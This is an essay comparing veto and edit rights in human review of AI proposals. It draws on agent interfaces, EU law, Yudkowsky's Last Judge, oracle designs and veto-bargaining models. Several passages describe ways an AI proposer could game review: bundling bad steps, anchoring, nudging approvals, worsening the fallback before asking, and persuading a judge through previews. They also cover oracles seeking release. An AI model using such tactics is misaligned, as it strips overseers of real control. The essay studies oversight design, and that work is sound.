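# Accept-or-reject versus editing: how much control each gives people over powerful AI systems

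## What reviewers can be allowed to do, and what it means to keep control

Human oversight of AI is the supervision of an AI system by at least one person with the authority to influence what it does. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of tutors who check students' chats with an AI, starts from roughly this definition. Some systems let the person only accept or reject what the AI proposes, while others let the person edit it first. The question of which arrangement gives people more control is an old one in politics, where legislatures vote on some bills with the right to amend them and on others without it. The question is newer for AI systems that write software and operate computers on someone's behalf.

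A proposal is an answer, action, plan or text that an AI system submits for review before it takes effect. The reviewer is the person or body that decides what happens to the proposal. The fallback, which political scientists call the status quo, is what happens if the reviewer says no.

### One plan, six kinds of right

Suppose an online shop keeps its orders in a database on an ageing server. An AI agent, a program that carries out long computer tasks with little supervision, proposes moving the database to a new server. Its plan has ten steps: list what the database holds, set up the new server, copy the tables, compare the two copies, pause the shop, copy the orders placed since the first copy, point the shop at the new server, reopen it, erase the old database an hour later, and cancel the lease on the old server.

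The engineer reviewing the plan likes all of it except step nine. She would keep the old database for a month in case the new one has a fault that nobody notices on the first night. The interface determines what she can do about step nine.

- A binary veto is the right to accept the proposal whole or reject it whole. She takes the move together with the erasure, or she stays on the old server.
- If she can reject with reasons, she writes "keep the old database for a month" and waits. The agent writes the next version, which may fix step nine, or fix it and change something else.
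- Striking out lets her delete step nine. If she leaves step ten alone, though, the hosting company wipes the server when the lease ends and she loses the old data anyway.
- A menu gives her several plans to choose from: say, the original, and one that keeps the old database but closes the shop for a whole weekend. Her own favourite is on the menu only if the agent put it there.
- With free editing she changes "an hour" to "thirty days" in step nine and moves step ten to match.
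- She can also write all ten steps herself and leave the agent to carry them out, for which she has to know how to move a database.

An edit right here means the right to change a proposal before it takes effect, as well as to accept or reject it. In its weak form, the engineer can only strike things out; in its full form, she can edit freely. Proposal power is the influence a party has over the outcome because it writes the options that others choose from. The agent holds nearly all of it at the top of the list, where the engineer has only a binary veto, and none at the bottom, where she writes the plan. The arrangements in between are harder to rank. A long and varied menu of plans may be worth more to her than the right to strike things out, but a menu of two near-identical plans is worth little more than a veto.

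Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, ranks interventions by the mental effort they take. The lowest level is rejection, as when a plant operator ignores an AI system's alert that a pump needs replacing. One level up, a warehouse manager changes the quantity in an automatic order. Above that, the plant operator changes the rule behind the decision by raising the pressure limit that triggers the pump alerts. The ranking seems right for the act of intervening. Noticing that something is wrong also takes effort, and that effort is the same for the two main rights, because the engineer has to spot the problem at step nine before she can use either a veto or an edit right.

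### The fallback, and the two parts of control

The value of a veto depends on the situation people are left in when they use it. The engineer loses little by rejecting the plan if the old server has years of life left. But if the hosting company switches it off on Monday, she will probably accept step nine, and would accept something worse. Whoever writes the proposal therefore benefits when the alternative to it is bad.

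Sometimes that state no longer exists. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, points out that when an agent asks only after it has done something irreversible, the exchange is "notification rather than control". The review lists what a person needs to be able to do: inspect the evidence, modify the plan, pause the work, revoke the agent's credentials and restore a safe state. A reject button alone falls well short of this.

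The fallback can also depend on how the reviewer says no. In Claude Code, the programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, a plain "No" in the main conversation stops the agent's turn and leaves things as they are. If the user adds a comment to the "No", the model receives it as the reason for the refusal and continues working, according to Anthropic's documentation, and can then make another proposal.

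Control has two parts, stopping bad outcomes and steering towards wanted ones. The proposal p has a true value v(p) to the reviewer, and the fallback f has a value v(f). A reviewer with a binary veto who judges correctly gets the larger of v(p) and v(f). She can never do worse than the fallback, so she has the first part of control, but she can steer only towards what the proposer chooses to offer. An edit right adds a set E of other plans she can write, and if she judges correctly she gets the best plan among p, f and everything in E.

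In the database example, if staying on the old server is worth 4 to the engineer, the agent's plan 6, and the same plan with a month's grace 10, then she gets 6 with a veto and 10 with the right to edit. By this arithmetic, the right to edit can never leave her worse off than the veto, since she doesn't have to use it.

The arithmetic makes two unsafe assumptions. The first is that the proposal stays the same, but a proposer that expects edits may write something different from one that expects a yes or a no. The second is that the reviewer makes no mistakes. A mistaken engineer with a veto still ends up with either the agent's plan, which may be terrible, or the old server, but one who can edit the plan can produce an outcome worse than both. For example, if she moves step seven ahead of step six, the shop switches over before the late orders arrive, and her correction may lose it a night's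 sales.

### Three yardsticks

To compare accept-or-reject and editing rights fairly, we need to measure what the reviewer must know, how easily the reviewer is persuaded, and how the proposer can game the interface.

Editing well takes more knowledge than using a veto well. To use a veto well, the engineer has to rank the plan against the fallback. To edit well, she must also know what would be better and whether her change breaks another step, as the lease in step ten would have undone the deletion of step nine. Reviewers both undercorrect, by letting a wrong AI output stand, and overcorrect, by marking a right one as wrong or changing it. How much a reviewer can know also depends on where in the work she is asked to review. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* observes that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a single command, and someone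 who sees every command may miss the one that matters among hundreds. For example, "Copy the tables" looks harmless in a ten-step plan even if the actual command skips a table.

Persuasion covers two effects that are easy to confuse. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's output because the system produced it. Anchoring is the influence of a first suggestion on later judgement. An engineer with automation bias approves step nine because she assumes the agent's choice was sound. An anchored engineer corrects it from an hour to a day, but would have written a month if she had started from a blank page. Automation bias can undermine the use of any right on the list, while anchoring is strongest where the reviewer has to supply her own number or text.

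The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, collects examples of failures in human oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In one experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described on paper. When a wrong machine recommendation came with a short, easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose the right treatment less often. This is an awkward result for designs that rely on explanations to help reviewers. The paper also reports an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that rates the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. That figure alone shows little about how well the officers reviewed the recommendations, because officers should usually agree with a good system. The EDPS itself acknowledges that the agreement may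 reflect trust in the tool.

The EDPS describes one remedy, which is to have reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the machine's. This takes little effort for a scan or a risk score, but for a ten-step migration plan the engineer would have to draft her own plan first, doing much of the work the agent was there to save.

A proposer can game a review to win approval it doesn't deserve. Under a binary veto, it can bundle an unwanted step with nine good ones. With a menu, it can surround its favourite with poor alternatives. Under free editing, it can open with an extreme figure to anchor the reviewer's edits, or hide the important line in a text too long for anyone to correct. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) warn in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* that agents might subtly nudge users towards approving their requests. None of this requires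 the AI to be scheming, and the interface's designer can bias the choice too. The University of Kent's *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?* gives the example of an interface where approval takes one click but rejection takes several steps or a written justification.

Repeated requests for approval also favour the proposer, because reviewers pay less attention as the requests continue, a decline known as approval fatigue. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* concludes that an approval step people pass routinely provides no oversight.

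Reviewers may also leave a formal right unused for reasons unrelated to the interface. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three groups. Advisers were allowed to override it, but the EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads and little training, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Drawing on work by Sterz and colleagues, the EDPS names four conditions for effective oversight: a means to intervene, the relevant information, the real freedom to overrule the system, and intentions that fit the role. The choice between a veto and an edit right mainly affects the means to intervene.

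### What current agents offer

Most of the six rights exist in products, though rarely all in the same one. Feng and colleagues found six recurring patterns in the interfaces of 22 agent systems. Three give the user something like an edit right: taking over the task midway, setting rules for when the agent must ask, and editing what the agent has stored about the user. The other three are visible plans and actions, a "watch mode" that requires the user's direct supervision around sensitive information, and sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what the agent can reach. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists similar checkpoints, including a preview of the plan and a confirmation before an irreversible step.

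*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 widely used agents, without testing them, and found that user controls varied. Three command-line agents asked for confirmation before sensitive operations such as editing files or running commands. Four browser agents asked only at high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. With five of the 30, users could not easily intervene between sending a request and getting the result. Twenty had some documented way to pause or stop them, while four that run autonomously had none documented.

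Claude Code lets users edit its plans freely, but when it asks to run a single command, they can only accept or reject it, with room for a comment. According to Anthropic, a user presented with a plan can approve it, approve it and then review each file edit, send it back with instructions, or rewrite it in a text editor. In the documentation's example of a command prompt, three of the four options approve the command. One simply approves it, another also stops Claude Code from asking again about similar commands, and the third also switches to automatic mode. In that mode, which recent versions use by default for interactive sessions, a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in the user's place. OpenAI's Codex, a competing agent, sends approval requests to the user by default but can route eligible ones to a reviewer agent. Whatever rights the interface grants, the reviewer is therefore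 sometimes another AI system.

The developer who builds an agent often decides what its reviewer can do. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, provides four responses to a proposed action: approve, edit, reject with feedback, or answer directly. The developer chooses which of these the reviewer gets for each tool. In one of LangChain's examples, the reviewer has all four when the agent proposes to write a file, but can only approve or reject a database command. Editing one action also doesn't determine what the agent does next. The documentation advises making edits conservatively, because a large change can lead the model to rethink its approach and run the tool several times or do something unexpected.

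### What EU law asks for

In the European Commission's consolidated text, *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems the Act classes as high-risk to deliver them so that overseers can, "as appropriate and proportionate", decide not to use a system or "disregard, override or reverse" its output. Overseers must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state", which in effect sets a requirement for the fallback too. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

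The article never mentions editing, and most of its list concerns stopping bad outcomes. Overriding an output may well include replacing it with one's own decision, and a provider could read it that way, but a system with a reject button, a way to undo and a safe stop would seem to satisfy the wording.

Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, objects that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The case of the Polish job centres supports this objection, since being aware of the bias would not have helped an adviser whose manager forbade overrides.

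None of this is binding yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules on high-risk systems. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I. Systems on the market before those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

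## Philosophical arguments for giving people one bit of control over a superintelligence

The engineer with the ageing server has a good claim to edit the agent's plan, because looking after the database is her job. A handful of programmers, or one person they appoint, would have a much weaker claim if they were reviewing a superintelligence's plan for everybody's future. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, two of the best-known writers on superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at almost every intellectual task), would give that reviewer a veto and little else.

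### The Last Judge

Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) uses "volition" to mean what Fred would ask for if he knew. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies this idea to humanity: a superintelligence would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were and had matured together, and would act where those wishes agree. Yudkowsky meant CEV as a starting process that could replace itself with whatever people turned out to prefer.

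Yudkowsky also asked what to do if the process runs as designed and harms people anyway. He suggested that the programmers could look at the predicted outcome before starting anything irreversible, or appoint a "Last Judge", someone tolerant and broad-minded who looks at the outcome and returns a 1 or a 0. He didn't commit to this. He thought whether anyone needs to look would depend on a theory of how to verify such an AI, which he was still working on.

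The judge may reject the outcome but not edit it. Yudkowsky argues that programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else, so altering a running CEV would amount to taking over the world. He allows refusal because anyone may decline to take part in a project or halt work already begun, and he says this would leave humanity no worse off than before. His rule is therefore "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." The rule applies only once the CEV is running. Until then, the programmers can edit the method freely, and he expects them to tinker with the starting process for years.

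To test his rules, Yudkowsky imagines advising al-Qaeda programmers who are building a superintelligence and sincerely fear getting it wrong. He would warn them against checking that humanity ends up following Islam, and he accepts the same restriction for himself. When a correspondent worried that the majority's extrapolated wishes might override a minority's rights, he refused to write a bill of rights into the process. He replied that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong, and the most he would allow was a Last Judge with an off switch.

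Yudkowsky also asks, "should the past have a veto over the future?" Americans of 1800, shown the America of 2000, might welcome the end of slavery, but he thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. By the same reasoning, something in a good future will horrify people today. This worry counts against the Last Judge as well as against editing. Limiting a judge from 1800 to one bit would stop her from rewriting the year 2000 to fit the tastes of her own century, but she could still reject it unless she was tolerant enough to accept tastes she didn't share.

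The claim that a refusal leaves humanity no worse off also depends on what happens after the refusal. The same paper warns that some careless project may destroy everyone, and that nobody knows when. If that project is close to finishing, switching off the careful one could leave the careless one to destroy everyone. Yudkowsky partly concedes this when he writes that it might be better to keep trying alternatives than to give up and let humanity perish.

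### Counting influence in bits

Yudkowsky measures the programmers' influence in bits. One bit is enough to choose between two possibilities, and each further bit doubles that number, so choosing one of N possibilities takes log₂ N bits. A single yes-or-no verdict carries a full bit if both answers are equally likely beforehand, and less otherwise. If everyone thinks the judge is 90% likely to approve, her verdict carries about 0.47 bits on average.

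If the first version of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) fails, Yudkowsky would let the programmers try others, with "at least three tries" in all, which he equates to 1.6 bits of influence over the future. He warns against flipping through sixteen versions. His figure of 1.6 bits assumes the programmers choose one of three versions. If they can also reject all three, there are four possible outcomes, which gives them two bits.

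| What the reviewer may do | Possible results | Bits, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject one plan | 2 | 1 |
| Choose one of three plans | 3 | 1.6 |
| Choose one of three plans or reject them all | 4 | 2 |
| Choose one of sixteen plans | 16 | 4 |
| Strike out any of the steps in a ten-step plan | 1,024 | 10 |
| Rewrite one twenty-word sentence from a vocabulary of 1,024 words | 2²⁰⁰ | 200 |

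Most strings of twenty words are nonsense, so the rewritten sentence carries well under 200 bits, but that is still far more than a few accept-or-reject verdicts can carry.

The number of bits doesn't reflect how much each choice matters. One bit that decides between survival and ruin matters more than 200 bits about the wording of a sentence. So the number of bits measures how much a reviewer can impose her own preferences on the result, which is what Yudkowsky objects to, but it is a poor measure of how much harm she can prevent.

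### How repeated vetoes turn into steering

Suppose the judge wants a kind of future that only one draft in a thousand would satisfy. If she can refuse as often as she likes, and the AI draws a fresh draft at random each time, she will see about a thousand drafts on average before she gets it. She will then have exercised about ten bits of control just by accepting or rejecting drafts. This is slow, since each extra bit doubles the expected number of drafts, but a superintelligence may be able to produce them quickly. A proposer that learns from refusals could get there much sooner, while one that resubmits the same plan gives her no way to steer. The value of repeated vetoes therefore depends on how the proposer responds to refusals, which can be studied with bargaining models.

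In the chapter *Choosing the criteria for choosing* of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) calls human review of an AI's plans before they take effect "ratification". He suggests that the reviewer should have a simple veto for preventing catastrophes, rather than the power to fine-tune the outcome, and that she could use it only a few times before the whole project ended. He argues that people who could send back every draft that didn't fully suit them would get a future shaped by their present preconceptions, with little room for surprise or growth. He also thinks they would gain little from this extra control, because the universe has enough resources to absorb some waste and a superintelligence that starts out roughly right may find its own way to the best result.

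There is also a safety reason to cap the number of tries. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later article by Yudkowsky and others, says that a project should not take a dozen tries at defining CEV, because whatever finally passed would probably be the first answer "all of whose remaining flaws were hidden".

To illustrate the size of the problem, suppose each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of being sound, and the judge approves every sound attempt and rejects nine in ten of the flawed ones.

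- With one attempt, the chance of launching a flawed AI is 9%, and the chance of launching a sound one is 10%.
- With three attempts, the chances are 22% and 25%.
- With sixteen, they are 46% and 51%.

The judge is as accurate on the sixteenth attempt as on the first, but each new attempt is another chance for her to approve a flawed design. In practice the risk would probably be higher, because designers repair the faults that somebody has noticed, which leaves the ones nobody has noticed. How many attempts to allow also depends on how safe the world is without the AI. With one attempt, nothing launches 81% of the time, which is fine if the world is safe without the AI and terrible if it isn't.

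### What looking does to the judge

The judge needs a preview of the outcome. Bostrom imagines first building an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, and asking it what would happen if people launched the AI meant to carry out CEV. The oracle could show pictures of the future, give figures for the highest, lowest and average well-being, tell the life stories of randomly chosen inhabitants, and point out things the operator hadn't thought to ask about. If the preview showed a ruined world, the builders would scrap the code.

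Bostrom sees drawbacks in letting people preview the outcome before they accept or reject it. Rival factions might agree to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) because each expects it to favor their views, then fall out when they see the result. Sponsors of a demanding moral scheme might lose their nerve when they learn what sacrifices it requires. He still concludes that a preview is prudent on balance. This seems right, since a quarrel among sponsors would be far less bad than the extinction a preview could help avoid.

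A worse danger is that the preview could alter the judge's mind. Arbital warns that a simulated future could contain "mind-hacking cognitive hazards". These could arise without anyone intending them, because if builders or an AI search through many possible futures for one the judge will accept, the search favours whatever most impresses the judge. The chosen future could also contain horrors the judge never sees, since a preview can show only a small part of it.

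Limiting the judge's reply to one bit does not protect her from persuasion, because the proposer can still send her pictures and life stories of any length. Once it has won her over, it needs only that one bit from her. If the proposer has fully captured the judge, it makes almost no difference whether she has a veto or a right to edit.

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) instead restricts what the AI can say. It makes the worst-case assumption that at least one possible answer would lead people to release the oracle from its confinement, and that the oracle would prefer that answer to all others. The paper's "low-bandwidth" oracle can choose only from a list of answers that people have good reason to think safe, which in the extreme case contains only yes and no.

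Small answers add up, much as repeated vetoes do. If people trust messages of up to five bits and have a question with 1,024 possible answers, they might ask two oracles for five bits each. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider this safe only if people can check the first half of the answer and reward the oracle for it before asking for the second half. Otherwise, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message.

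Their other design, the "counterfactual" oracle, may give answers of any length. Usually people read its answer only after it has shut down with no reward. On rare, randomly chosen occasions, nobody ever reads the answer, and an automatic system later checks it against what happened and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The oracle therefore earns nothing by manipulating readers. As a demonstration, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Its error fell to zero for predictions that nobody saw, but not for published ones, because publishing a prediction changed the profit in their set-up.

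Scoring hidden forecasts wouldn't work for the Last Judge's preview, because the automatic system can score a forecast only if the predicted events happen. People would sometimes have to launch the superintelligence without having read the oracle's forecast. The low-bandwidth oracle could tell the judge that the future is acceptable, but she would have to take its word for it. Letting her inspect more evidence would also give the oracle more opportunity to persuade her.

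### Judges who exist only as calculations

Another way to protect a living judge is to replace her with a prediction of what better-informed people would decide. Arbital describes a three-step scheme for doing this. The scheme responds to the fear that most humans might turn out, even after extrapolation, to be "selfish bastards" who would vote to let themselves own artificial people as slaves.

1. The AI works out everyone's CEV, and then the CEV of the people who contributed to the project. The contributors' version gets an up-or-down vote on everyone's, and "not any kind of detailed correction".
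2. If the vote is no, the AI recalculates everyone's CEV without the parts that would ignore other people's welfare if they had unchecked power. The contributors' version votes again.
3. If the vote is no again, the AI shuts down safely and people think again.

The scheme has three possible endings, so the contributors have about 1.6 bits of control, the same as with Yudkowsky's three tries. It also softens his 2004 position that adjusting CEV in advance to rule out a selfish majority is dangerous. The scheme prepares that adjustment beforehand and applies it if there is a veto.

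Two further details deal with gaming. The AI removes any concern about the coming vote from the people it extrapolates, so that the vote can't shape the proposal. It also removes from the voters any thought that the next option might be better, so that they judge only whether this one is too horrible to allow. Strategic thoughts can't be removed from living people, so a real veto encourages proposers to offer just enough to pass and reviewers to refuse in the hope of a better offer.

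*The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a veto of this kind may be useful but does not make the choice of goal any less urgent. It describes several ways the veto could fail. The switch may not work. Reckless builders who feel sure of their goal may remove it. Careful builders may disable it after several vetoes, because they suspect a fault and fear that a rival is about to launch something worse.

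In a stranger scenario, the builders try to extrapolate a man named Steve but misunderstand what a human mind is, and they create something that isn't quite Steve. It knows it was never human and feels uneasy about blocking a project that humans began, so it approves a terrible outcome. Steve never saw what was wrong with the goal, so he doesn't object, and neither does the AI, which is pursuing that goal.

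The post adds that a veto could make matters worse. By catching AIs that malfunction, it may help builders accurately achieve a bad goal, and it may give them false confidence, like a driver who thinks a seatbelt prevents every crash injury. The Steve scenario is speculative and applies only to extrapolated judges. The disabled switch is much more plausible and threatens a living judge just as much. The Polish job advisers also had a formal right to say no, but their managers forbade them to use it.

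### Who may steer, and what a person can check

The moral argument against edit rights concerns who has the right to steer the future. It applies only when a small group is deciding for everyone and the AI's proposal represents everyone better than the group does. The engineer who rewrites step nine usurps no one's authority. A legislature has a better claim to amend a plan for the future than a team of programmers does, and Yudkowsky himself expects people to decide by direct vote once they are wise enough. The argument also doesn't apply to an AI that pursues its developer's commercial aims, because correcting its plans doesn't override the will of humanity.

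The safety argument for letting people only accept or reject is that editing takes more knowledge than refusing, for both the judge and the engineer. The engineer may recognise a ruined future without knowing how to repair the process that led to it. The argument rests on the factual claim that people are better at spotting bad proposals than at fixing them, and its strength depends on how well they can foresee an edit's effects. The engineer can mostly foresee the effects of changing "an hour" to "thirty days", but not those of changing one line of a superintelligence's goals.

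The moral and safety arguments conflict over whether anyone should look at the result before it takes effect. Arbital imagines ancient Greeks who build a CEV machine. If they look at the result, its lack of glorious deaths in combat may horrify them, and they will be tempted to override it. If they refuse on principle to look, a bug may turn their world into paperclips. Arbital proposes a compromise in which one person looks and answers 1 or 0, and nothing else reaches the programmers after a 0. The volunteer might even sit in a room with explosives that go off on a 0, so that no account of what was wrong can guide the next attempt. This fits the moral argument but is a poor way to debug a machine, because the programmers learn only that something was wrong.

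*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) extends the moral case to the veto itself. It argues that people should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that revise their values through moral argument, because such AIs could be more virtuous, more intelligent and faster than people. The essay answers the objection that this disenfranchises humans by arguing that keeping humans in charge could disenfranchise far more digital minds, and that humans could keep control of the resources nearest to them. If present values are as mistaken as the essay supposes, people with only a veto could prevent a better future just as surely as people who can edit an AI's decisions.

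Even so, Bentham's Bulldog sets conditions for the handover. The AIs must show strong evidence that they are not scheming, must have made good decisions when less was at stake, and must remain willing to change their values. Somebody has to decide whether they have met those conditions, and Bentham's Bulldog also expects people to make specific decisions along the way, such as whether to give AIs control of the legal system. Arbital recommends starting with an AI that carries out limited tasks, because it considers CEV far too difficult a goal for anyone's first superintelligence.

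## Bargaining models: what a veto is worth against whoever writes the proposal

In 1978 the political economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal published a model in which one party writes a proposal and another can only accept or reject it. Researchers have since applied it to presidents who receive bills from Congress, courts that review laws and voters who decide on budgets. Because the proposer in the model has its own aims, the model covers a case set aside in the argument for the Last Judge, where the proposed plan serves its author better than the people it affects.

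### One offer on a line of outcomes

Each possible outcome is a point on a line. The reviewer's favourite is 0 and the proposer's is 10, and each dislikes an outcome in proportion to its distance from their own favourite. The gap of 10 between the two favourites is the proposer's bias. In the database example, 0 could stand for keeping the old database for a month, numbers above 0 for erasing it sooner than the engineer would like, and numbers below 0 for keeping the old server longer than she would like.

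The proposer makes one offer, which becomes the outcome if the reviewer accepts it. If she rejects it, the outcome is the fallback. Both parties know the rules, the fallback and each other's favourite outcomes.

To solve the model, start with her decision. With a fallback of −4, she accepts anything from −4 to 4, since nothing in that range is further from 0 than the fallback. The proposer can work this out too, so it offers 4, the acceptable outcome closest to 10. She ends up 4 away from her favourite, exactly where a rejection would have left her. (The model assumes that she accepts when she is indifferent. If she didn't, the proposer could offer 3.99.)

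| Fallback | What she accepts | Outcome with a veto | Her gain over the fallback | Outcome with an edit right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −12 | −12 to 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| −4 | −4 to 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | only 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −4 to 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

With a fallback of −12, the proposer gets its favourite outcome, 10. The reviewer gains 2, but only because the proposer does not want to go beyond 10. With a fallback of 0, the veto protects her completely. With a fallback of 4, the outcome stays at 4, because she would accept only changes that move it further from the proposer's favourite.

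If d is the distance between the fallback and the reviewer's favourite outcome, 0, then a veto gives her an outcome of d or 10, whichever is smaller. With no say, she would get 10. If the fallback is −4, the outcome under a veto is 4, so the veto is worth 6 to her. The right to edit is worth another 4, because an informed reviewer who can edit will write 0. The next section covers models in which she may not be informed.

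If the fallback drops from −4 to −10, the proposer's result rises from 4 to 10. An agent that let the old server's lease run down before asking for approval would improve its bargaining position in the same way, whether or not anyone designed it to.

Cameron and McCarty (2004) also conclude in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* that when the proposer knows exactly what the reviewer will accept, it never sends her anything she would reject, so she never uses her veto. The number of rejections therefore can't be used to measure how much power the veto has. A log of a thousand approvals and no rejections is as consistent with a reviewer whose fallback is 0, and who gets everything she wants, as with one whose fallback is −12.

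### Plans that settle several issues

Suppose the engineer scores plans on erasure (how soon the old database disappears) and slowness (how slow the shop is), and her favourite plan scores 0 on both. The old server erases nothing, so it scores 0 on erasure, but it scores 5 on slowness. The agent wants 10 on erasure and 0 on slowness. If the engineer judges plans by their straight-line distance from her favourite, she accepts any plan within 5 of it, because the old server is 5 away. The agent's best offer is then a fast server with an erasure score of 5.

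She had no complaint about erasure under the fallback, but the agent used the slowness of the old server to win a concession on it. Bundling generally works this way. If she could strike out the early erasure and keep the rest, she would get 0 on both, provided the move still worked without early erasure.

Legislatures can choose whether to allow amendments, and the timing of that choice matters. *Committee proposals and restrictive rules* (Banks 1999) models a committee that proposes a bill and a legislative majority that then decides whether to allow amendments (an open rule) or forbid them (a closed rule). When policy has more than one dimension, the majority almost always picks the closed rule in equilibrium, and the outcome can be arbitrarily close to what the open rule would have produced. The committee apparently has to write a bill good enough that the majority is willing to give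 up amending it.

In Banks's model, legislators see the bill before they give up the right to amend it, so this result doesn't show that a closed rule is harmless in general. An engineer who could edit a plan but reads and approves it as written is in a similar position. If the interface has no edit button, the Romer–Rosenthal model applies instead, and a proposer that knows the engineer can't edit the plan can exploit that.

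An edit right doesn't always remove proposal power either. In *Policy-Specific Information and Informal Agenda Power*, Hirsch and Shotts add quality to the model, so that everyone prefers a well-designed bill to a badly designed one, whatever its direction. Sometimes the work that went into a bill improves only the version the committee wrote. The legislature can then move the bill to its own favourite outcome, but it loses that quality.

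Suppose the legislature's favourite outcome is 0, its dislike of an outcome x is x², and the committee's bill has a quality of 9. If the legislature amends the bill to 0, the bill loses its quality and is worth 0 to the legislature. Unamended, the bill is worth 9 − x², so the legislature accepts it at any x up to 3. An agent that has tested its ten-step plan from end to end has a similar advantage over the engineer, because nobody has tested her edited version. The advantage shrinks if she can easily rerun the tests.

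### When the proposer doesn't know what she will accept

Real reviewers do reject proposals, so the basic model must be wrong somewhere. The usual fix is to assume the proposer is unsure what the reviewer wants. This is easiest to follow with the fallback at 0, the proposer's favourite still at 10, and the reviewer's favourite somewhere in between.

Cameron and McCarty give an example with two possible reviewers (their numbers are multiplied by ten here). A strict reviewer wants 2.5 and accepts anything up to 5. A moderate one wants 6 and accepts anything up to 12. The proposer can offer 5, which both accept, or gamble on 10, which only the moderate reviewer accepts. The gamble is the better choice if the chance of facing the strict reviewer is below one half. Vetoes happen when the proposer gambles and faces the strict reviewer, and the model predicts more of them the further apart the proposer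 and reviewer are likely to be.

The moderate reviewer has a reason to pass herself off as strict, so the proposer has a reason to discount what she says she wants. If the proposer believed she was moderate, it would offer 10, which is 4 away from her favourite. If it believed she was strict, it would offer 5, which is only 1 away.

In 1989 the economist Steven Matthews worked out how much information a reviewer can convey to a proposer whose aims are opposed to hers. In the version Cameron and McCarty present, with four kinds of reviewer, the most informative equilibrium has only two messages. A reviewer who prefers the proposer's favourite to the fallback may say so, and all the others issue the same threat to veto. The threat wins a larger concession, and some reviewers who issue it are bluffing. Being able to reject with reasons therefore gives a reviewer more control than a bare veto,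 but against such a proposer her detailed reasons may achieve little more than a threat.

#### Offering a menu

A proposer that fears a veto can also offer the reviewer a menu, from which she picks one item or rejects them all. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2021) works out the best menu for a proposer that can commit to it but cannot make side payments. In the model, the reviewer's loss is the square of the distance between the outcome and her favourite.

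Simple cases show what drives the result. Suppose the proposer wants the average outcome to be as high as possible, up to 10, and knows only how likely each outcome between 0 and 10 is to be the veto holder's favourite.

| Where the reviewer's favourite probably lies | Average outcome if the menu is everything from 0 to 10 | Average outcome if the only offer is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere from 0 to 10, equally likely | 5.0 | 5.0 |
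| Near the fallback (the likelihood falls steadily to nothing at 10) | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Near the proposer's favourite (the likelihood rises steadily from nothing at 0) | 6.7 | 7.5 |

With the full menu, she picks her favourite. With the single offer of 10, she accepts if her favourite is at least 5. When her favourite is probably near the fallback, the menu beats any single offer. The best single offer is about 6.7, which yields an average of 3.0.

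- The full menu is best for any proposer with a concave utility function (one that makes it neutral or averse to risk) if the likelihood of the reviewer's favourite never rises between the fallback and the proposer's favourite.
- Offering only its own favourite is best if the proposer's loss is proportional to distance and that likelihood never falls.
- A menu that runs from some minimum up to the proposer's favourite is best if the proposer's loss is linear or quadratic and the likelihood is log-concave, as a bell curve is. The full menu and the single offer are the extreme cases of this.

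A reviewer whose favourite option is on the full menu gets exactly what an edit right would give her, even though the proposer acts in its own interest. But the proposer offers a shorter menu when it expects the reviewer to agree with it, because a veto is then less of a risk. A more risk-averse proposer offers a longer menu.

All this depends on her wishes staying private. If her favourite is 3 and the proposer finds out, it will replace the menu with a single offer of 6, which is as far from 3 as the fallback is. An AI system that keeps a detailed memory of a user's past approvals could learn a lot about what she will accept. Letting users edit that memory, as some agents do, may therefore matter more than it seems to.

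The menu also contains only what the system can come up with. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that an AI system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority while managers keep the formal right to sign off. Park tested models on business decisions that included legitimate reasons to change a recommendation, and compared Meta's Llama before and after the training meant to make it safe and helpful. After this training, Llama was much less able to change its recommendation. The vendor intends some of that rigidity, such as a refusal to recommend something dangerous, but a manager choosing from the model's suggestions may never learn which options the training ruled out.

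### Rejecting more than once

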